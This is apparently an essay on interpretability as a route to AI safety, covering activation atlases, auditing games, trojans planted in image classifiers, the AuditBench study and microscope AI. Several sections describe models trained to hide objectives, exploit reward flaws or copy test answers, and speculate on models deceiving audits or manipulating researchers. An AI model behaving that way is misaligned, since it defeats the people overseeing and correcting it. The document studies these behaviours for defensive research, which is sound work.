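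For cancers, the pathologists' agreement was 0.82 for broad groups in a set of five cancer types, 0.37 for broad groups in a set of eleven, and 0.11 when they had to name the exact type in the larger set. They also agreed less on real images as the distinctions became finer, so the atlas was not the only cause of the low agreement. Gustav and colleagues measured whether experts saw the same thing in a picture but did not test whether the model used it, and they recommended treating the pictures as exploratory summaries instead of causal explanations.

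### One piece of work, three sets of reasons

The Distill article and the announcements by Google and OpenAI all appeared on the same day, but they justified the work differently.

In their Distill article, Carter and colleagues mainly wanted to understand what networks had learned. They thought this could build confidence in models and reveal where a network "isn't doing what we want". They also hoped it would give researchers better feedback than a single error rate, since people designed networks largely by trial and error. They devoted more space to new tools, such as programs for painting with concepts like "tree" instead of colours, or searching a collection of images by visual ideas that have no name. They did not mention safety or auditing.

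Google's post, which Carter signed, does not mention safety or auditing either. It presents the atlas as a machine-learned alphabet for images and expresses the hope of making machine learning "more accessible and interpretable". The first paragraph mentions self-driving systems, but only as an example of where people use neural networks. The post attributes the baseball shortcut to "this research model", which may have reassured readers that the flaw was not in a Google product.

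In OpenAI's post, Olah and Schubert argued that understanding neural networks matters for safety as well as for scientific curiosity. They wrote that ignorance of how networks work limits people's ability to "audit neural networks" and ensure that they are safe when the stakes are high. Engineers can review the code of critical software, or even prove that it behaves correctly, but they could not review a network in a comparable way. Olah and Schubert presented the atlas as a way for people to discover problems they had not anticipated, and called the collaboration with Google "safety-relevant research".

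The comparison with software review sets a high standard, because a reviewer can follow every path through a program, including paths that almost never run, while an atlas summarizes what usually happens in a network. Olah and Schubert did not claim that atlases met this standard.

The Google post used the baseball example, while OpenAI used the noodles because they are correlated with woks but don't make something a wok. Olah and Schubert compared this to fairness and bias, where a model might rely on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. Olah repeated the comparison to VentureBeat that day and said that being able to audit models might be really important "to the extent that we're worried" about how people might use them in the real world.

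The difference could reflect the two companies, their audiences, or the people who wrote the posts. Olah had contributed substantially to writing the Distill article, so he was willing to publish the same work without the safety argument. At OpenAI, Amodei, who had discussed interpretability and safety with the group a year earlier, gave feedback on the announcement, among others. OpenAI's post gave auditing as a main reason for the work, but it described only the dangers of systems already in use or close to it and did not mention AGI.

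## The 2019 case for interpretability as a safety strategy

On 1 November 2019, Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. OpenAI's announcement of activation atlases almost eight months earlier had described auditing as a way to find flaws in the kinds of systems people already used. Hubinger extended the argument to AGI and added three more ways interpretability could help.

Hubinger wrote the post, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in a comment. It is therefore good evidence of Olah's views at the time, though not of his reasons for making the first pictures four years earlier.

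Hubinger gave the four routes in Olah's order of importance:

1. Auditing: developers inspect a model before releasing it, and start again if they find a problem.
2. Deliberate design: researchers build better models by understanding how existing ones work.
3. Feedback on process: people train a model on how it reaches its answers, as "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" had proposed.
4. Microscope AI: people read knowledge out of a model instead of letting it act.

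All four routes require people to read a network's internals accurately, and to keep doing so as AI becomes more capable. Olah thought this was possible. Hubinger described that belief as one of the biggest differences between Olah and many other people in AI safety.

### A second chance before release

Hubinger called auditing a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second try after a bad shot. Developers train a model and examine it with every tool they have. If it has learned something dangerous, such as a goal that matched the intended one only during training, they throw it away and train another.

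Suppose that half of all training runs produce a flawed model, and that an audit catches 80% of the flawed models and passes all the sound ones. Out of 100 models, 60 pass and 10 of those are flawed, so a released model has a one in six chance of being flawed instead of one in two. But if the flawed models can hide their flaws from the audit, all 100 pass and the chance is still one in two. Hubinger expected the second chance to help with ordinary failures, as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

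Training a new network also helps only if the developers change something. InceptionV1 associated noodles with woks, probably because of its training photographs, and a new network trained on the same photographs would probably learn the same association.

The Clarity team wanted to find problems reliably when auditing a network, without having to "get lucky". To measure progress, the team played the "auditing game". One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out what changed. They may use interpretability tools but may not look at examples of the network's mistakes.

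The game gives a clear score because somebody knows the right answer, whereas nobody knew how many flaws the group had missed when it searched InceptionV1 with an atlas. The dog and cat example is also difficult because neither animal alone causes the mistake. Hubinger reported no results from the game, and Filan wrote in his later review that it would be good to know how well the auditors had done.

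### Trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran a larger test of the same kind. They planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, a common image classifier. A trojan is a hidden flaw that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when it sees a trigger. These are four of them:

| Trigger | Wrong answer | How often it worked |
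|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji pasted into any photograph | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Any photograph redrawn with the texture of elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Strawberry pasted into a photograph of a red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Fork that happens to be in the photograph | Cicada | 30.8% |

The strawberry trigger works only in combination with a wolf, so it resembles the Clarity team's example. To plant a trojan of the first three kinds, the researchers altered about one training image in 3,000. For triggers like the fork, they only changed the labels of photographs that already contained the object. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

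They then used nine tools to generate pictures of possible triggers for each wrong answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. None of the tools helped people find the right trigger more than half the time, and none was generally successful for textures such as elephant skin.

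Feature visualization had mixed results. Casper and colleagues saw no compelling evidence that it helped when it used the wave representation from 2017. When a small network generated the images instead, pictures of the target class were among the most useful. Pictures of ten inner neurons that strongly supported the class were less useful. The researchers thought this was because a network usually recognizes a trigger through many neurons together, and the neurons that support a class also respond to many irrelevant things.

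This is a discouraging result for auditing, since the task was in some ways easier than the Clarity team's game. The tools started with the class that each trojan produced, and the participants had a list of possible triggers, but an auditor would have neither. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find. However, the participants answered a 13-question survey, whereas an expert could spend weeks on one network, running experiments and combining several tools. People who saw the pictures from all nine tools did slightly better than those who saw pictures from any single tool, though the difference was not statistically significant.

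Heatmaps did badly even when the images already contained the trigger they were meant to highlight. Most of the 16 attribution methods tested struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the game on a language model. They trained it to exploit flaws in how its trainers rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

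Players cannot repeat a game like this once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and provided 56 models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another writes programs that appear to work only because it has copied the test answers into them.

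Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right.

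| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat and many imitations of a user | 53.2% |
| Chat and many replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. A second AI writes many varied prompts for the model, and the investigator reads the replies. In the last row, the researchers changed the model's activations to make it more honest. The model then often admitted to faults it did not have, and the investigator followed false leads.

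The tools that examined models' internals helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confession. On these models, the investigator succeeded 46.9% of the time on average with such tools, compared with 40.2% with chat alone. On models with stricter training, the tools lowered the investigator's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

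The prompting tools also had limits. Continuing raw text worked best on the models trained on documents, partly because those models would produce more text of the same kind. If a flaw arose naturally, there might be no such text to produce. For models that were trained on conversations and had the stricter training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

One case shows how tools that examine a model's internals could help. A model was biased against laws to regulate AI, and the investigator discovered this in only one of 16 attempts when it chatted with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, it found the bias in eight attempts, after noticing features related to AI governance and criticism of government and then asking about AI policy. But two of the prompting tools led to success in 15 attempts.

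In another case the investigator had useful evidence but did not know how to use it. For the model that copied in test answers, the autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming contest problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that a tool can produce good evidence without making an audit more successful, and expected this gap might narrow as investigators became more capable. Much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 were available by December 2026.

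Better tools may also help. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that AI investigators auditing a deliberately misaligned model did better with text descriptions of its activations than with other methods. With these descriptions, they could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

A general problem with planted flaws is that planting them can leave traces. "AuditBench" cites work by Julian Minder and colleagues, who compared a model's activations before and after additional training. An AI agent with these comparisons identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. In 2019, the Clarity team was working on a similar idea, which Hubinger called model diffing. The aim was to find systematically how two models differ in their high-level concepts, which activation atlases did badly. In the original auditing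 game, the auditor had no earlier version of the network to compare. A developer usually has one, but comparing the two versions only helps if the flaw arose between them.

The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than the 2019 argument. Auditors can find many hidden flaws, and examining a model's internals sometimes helps, but varied prompting has often worked better. However, most of the prompting results come from models that were not very good at hiding things. Internal tools would matter most for a model that recognized the audit and behaved well throughout. Hubinger had excluded that case when he described the second chance.

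### Deliberate design

The second route was to change machine learning generally. Olah wanted researchers to improve models by understanding them instead of by trial and error. Hubinger wrote that researchers might then also have a better idea of when a model would fail.

Olah also expected a less direct benefit, which he explained by comparing AI to bridges. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood might not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse the structure of one bridge, they would notice when nobody had done so for another. In 2019 it was normal for developers not to know how their models worked. If it became normal to understand at least part of a model, people might start to find the remaining ignorance alarming.

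Rohin Shah supported the idea in the comments. He argued that in nearly every technical field, people make things that do what they want by understanding the parts and combining them deliberately, and that things put together at random either fail or have unintended side effects. He thought AI seemed to be an exception only because outsiders did not see all the random combinations that had failed.

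Olah gave an example of how this might work. Researchers usually learn little more from a machine learning experiment than whether the error went up or down. By studying InceptionV1, his team had learned that a group of neurons for detecting three-dimensional curvature all formed in one place. Someone who wanted a network to detect curvature better could try adding neurons there.

In practice, he said, while his team was thinking about where a few extra neurons might help, somebody else had added a lot of new layers, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. He considered the existing approach, including programs that automatically search for good network designs, a "formidable" competitor. He had also asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted it to tell them how to improve their models.

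Steven Byrnes, another commenter, pointed out that the argument combined understanding what a particular trained network has learned with understanding why a certain design and training method work well. Feature visualization helps with the first, while deliberate design needs the second. Olah replied that many people expected the first to lead to the second, because understanding a trained model gives much richer feedback than an error rate. He admitted it was unclear how much this would help. If it did, it would also speed up progress in AI, a downside Olah thought was worth accepting.

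The clearest later connection between design and understanding runs in the opposite direction, with changes in design making a network easier to interpret. Nick Cammarata worked on the interpretability of InceptionV1 with Olah at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) reports that when the group first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Engineers have since changed the design of networks to help deep layers learn. With such improvements, and the same network size and training data, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

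If Cammarata is right, engineers unintentionally made networks easier to understand through ordinary attempts to improve performance. Olah had hoped for the reverse, that understanding networks would improve their performance.

### A network as readable code

Olah thought researchers could turn a neural network's weights into code that people could understand, roughly the reverse of what a compiler does when it turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. Hubinger reported that the resulting code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Olah believed the translation was possible because networks seemed to learn meaningful features and because people could, with enough effort, inspect every neuron.

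One pattern that the Clarity team had found in many networks gives an idea of what such code might look like. To recognize a dog, the network detects dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately, then combines the two. In simplified form:

$$a_{\text{dog}} = \max(0,\; a_{\text{left}} + a_{\text{right}})$$

A person can read this as "there is a dog if there is a dog facing left or a dog facing right". Researchers call a small group of connected neurons like this a circuit. The team published its work on InceptionV1's circuits in Distill, in a series of articles that began with "Zoom In" in 2020.

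Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, asked in a comment what it would mean for the code to be faithful to the network. It could mean that the code gave exactly the same outputs, or only that it captured the important parts. He doubted that exactly matching outputs were possible, because networks work with continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel does not. He was not sure how capturing only the important parts would work. He suggested starting with a network of about 100 neurons that solved a toy problem.

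Gabriel Goh, a member of the Clarity team, answered after discussing the question with Olah. He said that faithfulness was a matter of degree, and that exactly identical outputs were nearly impossible because of rounding in computer arithmetic. He proposed, as a working definition, that the readable version should be able to replace the original network without affecting its final accuracy. People could round the weights and remove any that made no difference, but the team did not want a mere approximation of the network. He answered Dai's other point by saying that people can understand numerical algorithms as well as code with discrete steps.

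Suppose the real dog neuron also has a tiny connection to a car detector:

$$a_{\text{dog}} = \max(0,\; 0.97\,a_{\text{left}} + 1.04\,a_{\text{right}} + 0.01\,a_{\text{car}})$$

If the activations are 4 for a dog facing left, 0 for a dog facing right and 3 for a car, the neuron's activation is 3.91, while the simplified formula gives 4. Goh's test would allow this change if the network stayed as accurate. But InceptionV1 has millions of weights, so many changes that look harmless could still add up to a large one.

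Goh's definition is a weaker standard for an audit than it sounds. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on as many as 20% of them if they make mistakes on different images. Rare behaviour is a bigger problem. If someone rewrote the network with the smiley emoji trojan as readable code and left the trojan out, the code would be just as accurate on photographs without emojis. It would meet the definition, but an auditor reading it would miss the trojan in the network.

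Goh said that his team was already attempting this on a fairly sophisticated vision model. In 2021, members of the group published an account of how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors, and used it to write the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand. This was a good test of their explanation, because someone who has misunderstood a mechanism will probably fail to rebuild it. But curve detectors are among the simpler parts of the network. Filan accepted in his review that the Circuits work revealed something about the insides of AI systems, but he did not expect its method of having people inspect weights and neurons manually to work for much larger models.

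By Goh's standard, sparse autoencoders later did badly on language models. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model gets when one layer's activations are replaced with a reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders. The model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Following a circuit through the model would require autoencoders at several layers, which could make the loss worse. Neel Nanda agreed that the problem seemed real but found it hard to convert such losses into computing power accurately, and thought autoencoders could still be useful.

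In the autumn of 2026, Goodfire made a more optimistic argument. Cammarata thinks the field was wrong to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He also thinks researchers can study the neurons directly, without an autoencoder. The best-known example of such packing was the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape found in both. In "Zoom In", he and Olah had rejected the idea that it responds to a subtle shared property.

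Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They found that most neurons are inactive or unimportant most of the time, and that people can describe them briefly in ways that predict when they activate. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) highlighted the study's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

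This comes much closer to Goh's standard than the autoencoders did, but the replacement still has some effect. An increase of 2.9% can matter more than it seems, because small improvements in prediction become much harder to achieve as models get better. Bushnaq had made the same point about autoencoders. Removing weak activations also only reduces the number of things to explain. The remaining 8% are still activations of the original network, and nobody has yet rewritten them as code. The reader praised the work but noted that nobody outside the leading companies could tell whether it applied to those companies' unpublished designs.

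Other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University, quoted in MIT Technology Review, considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's because a person can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how billions of them work together to produce an answer.

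The two largest companies in this field had already become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Its main aim had been to understand models completely by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its activations into text was going well.

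Anthropic therefore gave up on complete explanation as its main goal and put more work into auditing, the first of the four routes. Its version of auditing has also changed. The 2019 post described an inspection before release, followed by a second attempt if necessary. Lindsey also wants to monitor models during training and after release, and to investigate why they have misbehaved. His examples of misbehaviour were attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which they can study without a complete account of how it works.

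### Whether stronger models are easier to read

Even if people could read InceptionV1 completely, they might not be able to read an AGI. Olah had a theory about this, which he liked to explain with a graph of how readable models are at different levels of strength. Hubinger's post describes it roughly as follows:

| Strength of the model | What its concepts are like | How readable it is |
|---|---|---|
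| Very simple, such as linear regression | A few weights with obvious meanings | Very |
| Weak neural network | Confused versions of the right concepts | Not very |
| Stronger neural network | Clearer concepts | Increasingly |
| About human level | Clear concepts that people share | Very |
| Far above human level | Clear concepts that are alien to people | Decreasingly |

Olah thought weak networks were hard to interpret because they lacked the capacity for the concepts they needed. His main evidence was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate image classifier. If he was right, audits would get easier as AI approached human level and would still work on the first AGI.

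One commenter asked where on the curve Olah would put AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human. Olah said he could only speculate without studying it, but he thought it must have concepts that human players lacked. He hoped that people could still learn them with effort. He noted that even ordinary image classifiers use ideas that are new to most people, and said he had learned a lot from them about telling dog breeds apart. He expected the concepts of stronger systems to be extremely useful to people but increasingly hard to learn. Hubinger was more optimistic about the last part of the curve. He thought readability might keep rising, or at least level off, if other AI systems helped people read the model.

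Filan was not convinced by the evidence. Better classifiers seem to use concepts close to human ones, but he thought it was hard to be confident about this without knowing how a network builds them. He also argued that a system can use simple concepts that are hard to find. People easily understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists find it very hard to recover those concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry.

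Zimmermann and colleagues tested part of the curve in 2023, using the experiment in which people predict which photograph will activate a unit more strongly. Their nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images, and accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to about 85%.

Networks were not easier to interpret when they were larger, more accurate, trained on more data or closer to humans in their decisions. The researchers had reasons to expect stronger networks to be easier to interpret. Larger networks have more units, so they might not need to put several features in one, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Two of the newest designs scored lower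 than GoogLeNet, and with generated pictures the scores seemed to fall as the networks' accuracy rose.

Training made some difference. With generated pictures, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples was much easier to read than an ordinary one, and easier than every other network except GoogLeNet. In two networks trained on 400 million images, later layers were easier to read than early ones. The researchers concluded that better performance does not by itself make a network readable, and that anyone who wants a readable network has to design for it.

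This is fairly strong evidence against a steady rise in readability, at least over this range and for single units. It does not rule out the whole curve, because all nine networks were far from human level in general ability, and the study did not include AlexNet, so it did not test the comparison Olah relied on. It also assumed that each unit stands for one feature. A strong network could have very clear concepts but spread each of them over many units, in which case people would do badly at predicting any single unit.

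Cammarata now argues, based on the result with the improved version of InceptionV1, that networks seemed hard to read partly because researchers lacked good enough ways to explain them. Zimmermann and colleagues had thought this was possible in theory, but they had used the two best methods available in 2023. Judging a neuron easy to interpret is also a lower standard than predicting its response to a new photograph, and people in the 2023 study did much worse when the photographs activated a unit only slightly less strongly. Running the same prediction test on the improved network would show whether its neurons are easier to understand.

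## Microscope AI: using a model for what it knows and not for what it does

The fourth of Olah's routes to safer AGI was to avoid building systems that act. He thought AI safety researchers had accepted too easily that someone would have to build agents, meaning AI systems that take actions to achieve goals, despite the dangers. Hubinger described the alternative, microscope AI, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*:

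1. Developers train a model to predict something, such as the next word in a text.
2. They inspect its internals with interpretability tools.
3. They work out what it has learned about the subject of its data.
4. People use that knowledge to decide what to do.

Olah explained the idea using Google Translate as an example. Someone who types in a French sentence gets an English one and learns little about either language. But to translate well, the network must have learned a lot about grammar and the meanings of words. A microscope would be an interface to that knowledge. A linguist could use it to find out, for example, which senses of a word the network distinguishes, without translating anything.

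Other people had already proposed AI systems that only provide information. An oracle answers questions, and a tool calculates and displays options. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes Holden Karnofsky's example of a tool, Google Maps, which scores possible routes and leaves the driving to the user. People rely on the output of both kinds of system, so a very capable one with the wrong goal could influence them through it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned, for instance, that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions. People using microscope AI would ignore the output and look for knowledge in the network itself.

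### Fonts, smiles and cubism

In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah wrote that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea of microscope AI and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term. Olah's 2015 telescope essay was another source of the idea.

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, Distill, December 2017) contrasted two views of what computers are for. In one, people give the machine a problem and take its answer, as they would with an oracle. In the other, the machine gives people new ideas and operations to think with, as algebra did for geometry. Carter and Nielsen thought AI researchers had neglected the second view in favor of the first.

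Their main example was a tool for designing fonts. An image of one letter has 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, but a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts could generate the letter from only 40 numbers. To make a font bolder, the tool averages these numbers over some bold fonts and over some ordinary ones, and adds part of the difference to the numbers $z$ for the user's font:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(\bar z_{\text{bold}} - \bar z_{\text{ordinary}})$$

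If each font were described by two numbers instead of 40, the bold fonts might average (3, 1) and the ordinary ones (1, 1). The difference would be (2, 0), and adding half of it to a font at (0, 4) would give (1, 4).

When the font tool thickens a capital A, it moves the crossbar down and thickens the outer edges faster than the inner ones, so the hole stays open. A simple program would thicken every stroke and soon fill the hole in. Professional designers make the same adjustments as the tool because they make the letter easier to read. The network learned this rule from its examples, without anyone programming it.

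But the tool applied the rule without stating it, so Carter and Nielsen had to notice it themselves. They wanted future models to identify the principles they had learned and present them to the user, which Carter and Nielsen called "a tall order". They also wondered whether someone could discover cubism by exploring a model trained only on earlier paintings. They considered this beyond the models of 2017 but worth aiming for.

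People can also learn something false from a model. In some models of faces, adding a smile also made the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs. Carter and Nielsen wrote that finding such biases required careful auditing, and that it was not yet clear how to make the audits exhaustive. With microscope AI, people studying a model's internals would likewise find facts about the world mixed with accidents of the dataset, and would need other evidence to tell them apart.

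The interface designer Bret Victor read a draft and told both authors by email that his notes might seem oppositional "because, well, I'm opposed" (Victor, 2017). He could not think of examples to support their claim that AI research had competed for funding and talent with research on augmenting people. The authors kept the claim in the published essay and thanked Victor for his feedback.

Carter and Nielsen hoped AI would greatly expand what people could think, and they did not discuss whether it might be dangerous. Their essay's acknowledgments thank Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, but its argument does not depend on AI posing a risk. Hubinger's version of the idea, published two years later, added the claim that people would be safer if they used AI this way.

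### Whether a microscope would be safe to build

Steven Byrnes argued in the comments on Hubinger's post that the important safety feature was a system's inability to model the consequences of its own outputs. To manipulate people, a system has to predict how they will react to what it tells them. An agent has to predict the effects of its outputs, such as when a robot anticipates what its motors will do so that it can vacuum a floor. Developers could build an oracle with or without this ability.

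Byrnes therefore wanted people to design the interface separately, so that the model's training would not shape it. He hoped the Clarity team would extract causal relationships as well as features, and even build a way to search those relationships for ways to reach a desired result. Hubinger replied that the team was working on such things. A search like that would do some of an agent's planning, though people would still decide whether to carry out the plan.

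The commenters disagreed about whether training a microscope was safe. Gurkenglas argued that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, while a microscope only has to build an internal model of the situation it is shown. Ofer replied that developers also train a predictor to answer questions correctly, such as what the next word is. Ofer thought a microscope differed from other models only in how people used it after training, so the training needed its own safety argument.

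This raised the question of whether a trained agent could serve as a microscope. Several readers saw no obstacle, since researchers could disconnect the agent from its controls and examine what it had learned. Olah thought agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had a much wider range of possible accidents than models trained to predict. These positions can both be correct, because researchers can inspect a trained agent as easily as a predictor of similar design, but the accidents Olah had in mind could happen during training.

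One commenter warned that a large enough training run might be dangerous even on an isolated computer, because the trained network could manipulate the researchers who examined it. Byrnes half-jokingly suggested encrypting the computation, running it in an underground bunker, and digging up the computer only after cutting the power. He added that a hostile system might still have left traps on the hard drive for whoever inspected it. Gurkenglas proposed telling the system almost nothing about the universe, so that it could not tailor an attack to humans. Byrnes thought that might be safer, but pointed out that such a system could not discover what causes Alzheimer's.

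Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, added a safeguard during training. Developers would use interpretability tools to check that the model was only predicting, and would stop if they found any optimization, meaning a search for whatever best achieves some goal. This proposal tries to produce a model with no goal, whereas most proposals for safe AI require developers to give a system the right one.

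The safeguard might fail because prediction and optimization are hard to separate. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this person to take?" probably has to search for good actions, and a model of a world that contains people will often need to answer such questions. Hubinger thought developers would have to exclude those questions, find a way to estimate the answers without optimizing, or make the questions safe in some other way. Even if the two can be separated, a model might begin to optimize and learn to deceive its developers before their tools could detect it.

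Hubinger also cited an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimization. No computer can be a perfect predictor, so the argument may not apply to real models. But Gwern found a related worry less theoretical after seeing GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model that had learned only to predict text yet could imitate agents well.

Microscope AI therefore depends on auditing, because people would have to check a network for dangerous optimization before they could safely study what it knows. In later auditing experiments with language models, auditors often failed to find behaviours that researchers had planted.

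### Competing with agents

Even a safe microscope AI would be of little use if everyone preferred agents. Gwern's essay gives two reasons to expect that preference. Both are about tool AIs, but they apply at least as strongly to microscope AIs.

The economic reason is that people are slow. If a person takes a share $h$ of the time needed for each decision, and the machine's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

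$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

With $h = 0.5$, a machine ten times faster makes the process only 1.8 times faster, and no machine can make it more than twice as fast. Gwern's example was automated share trading, where a firm that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. People can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, people once helped by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because their computer could exploit a mistake by a person on the other team.

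The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next, and how long to think about a problem. A medical trial that can stop early, for instance, often needs only a fraction of the patients a fixed trial does. Gwern added that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

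The economic argument is weaker for microscopes in one respect, because people can reuse knowledge. A doctor who has learned the cause of a disease from a network does not have to consult the network about every patient. Reading the network might take years, but people would have to do it only once. Reusing knowledge does not help with tasks where each case is different and speed matters, such as trading.

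Hubinger made a similar distinction in 2020. He thought microscope AI would be no use for fine motor control, or for small decisions not worth a person's time. It might be enough for running a company or directing AI research, where a few very good decisions matter most and paying a person to make them costs relatively little. Some customers might even prefer a human decision-maker because people are easier to negotiate with. He still called performance perhaps the biggest uncertainty about the proposal. He also did not know how much it would cost to extract what a predictor had learned, because that depended on tools that did not yet exist.

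Olah mostly agreed with Gwern. He thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and was betting mainly on the other three routes, though he still had some hope that the field might change direction. Hubinger suggested that the leading group of AI developers might be so far ahead that it could use only microscopes for a while and spend that time learning how to align agents.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

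Daniel Filan proposed Go as a practical test of microscope AI in his review of the post. Go programs stronger than the best human players had been available for several years, and people had learned a lot from the programs' moves and calculated odds of winning. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs. He was not sure whether anyone had tried hard enough, but he thought microscope AI ought to work on Go if it was promising.

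Researchers had more success with chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without using human games. McGrath and colleagues nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). One of their methods was non-negative matrix factorization, which Olah's group had used on images in 2018. Their results showed that AlphaZero had rediscovered ideas people already knew, but the aim of microscope AI is to learn new ideas from a model.

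Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that people did not have, and published their final results as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and others it had rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that scored the preferred continuation higher at every step $t$:

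$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations for the preferred and rejected continuations. Suppose these are (3, 1) and (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) then gives scores of 3 and 1 and passes, while (0, 1) gives 1 and 2 and fails. The researchers favoured directions with few non-zero numbers to keep each concept as simple as possible.

Most of the directions were not useful, and the researchers filtered them in two stages. They first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept behind each direction from examples and apply it to new positions, which removed 97.6% of the directions. They then compared how well they could rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and in grandmasters' games. They discarded 27.1% of the remaining directions because AlphaZero's games did not consistently give the better match.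 Out of 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would survive both stages.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts. Each first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
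|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The seemingly minor pawn move exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

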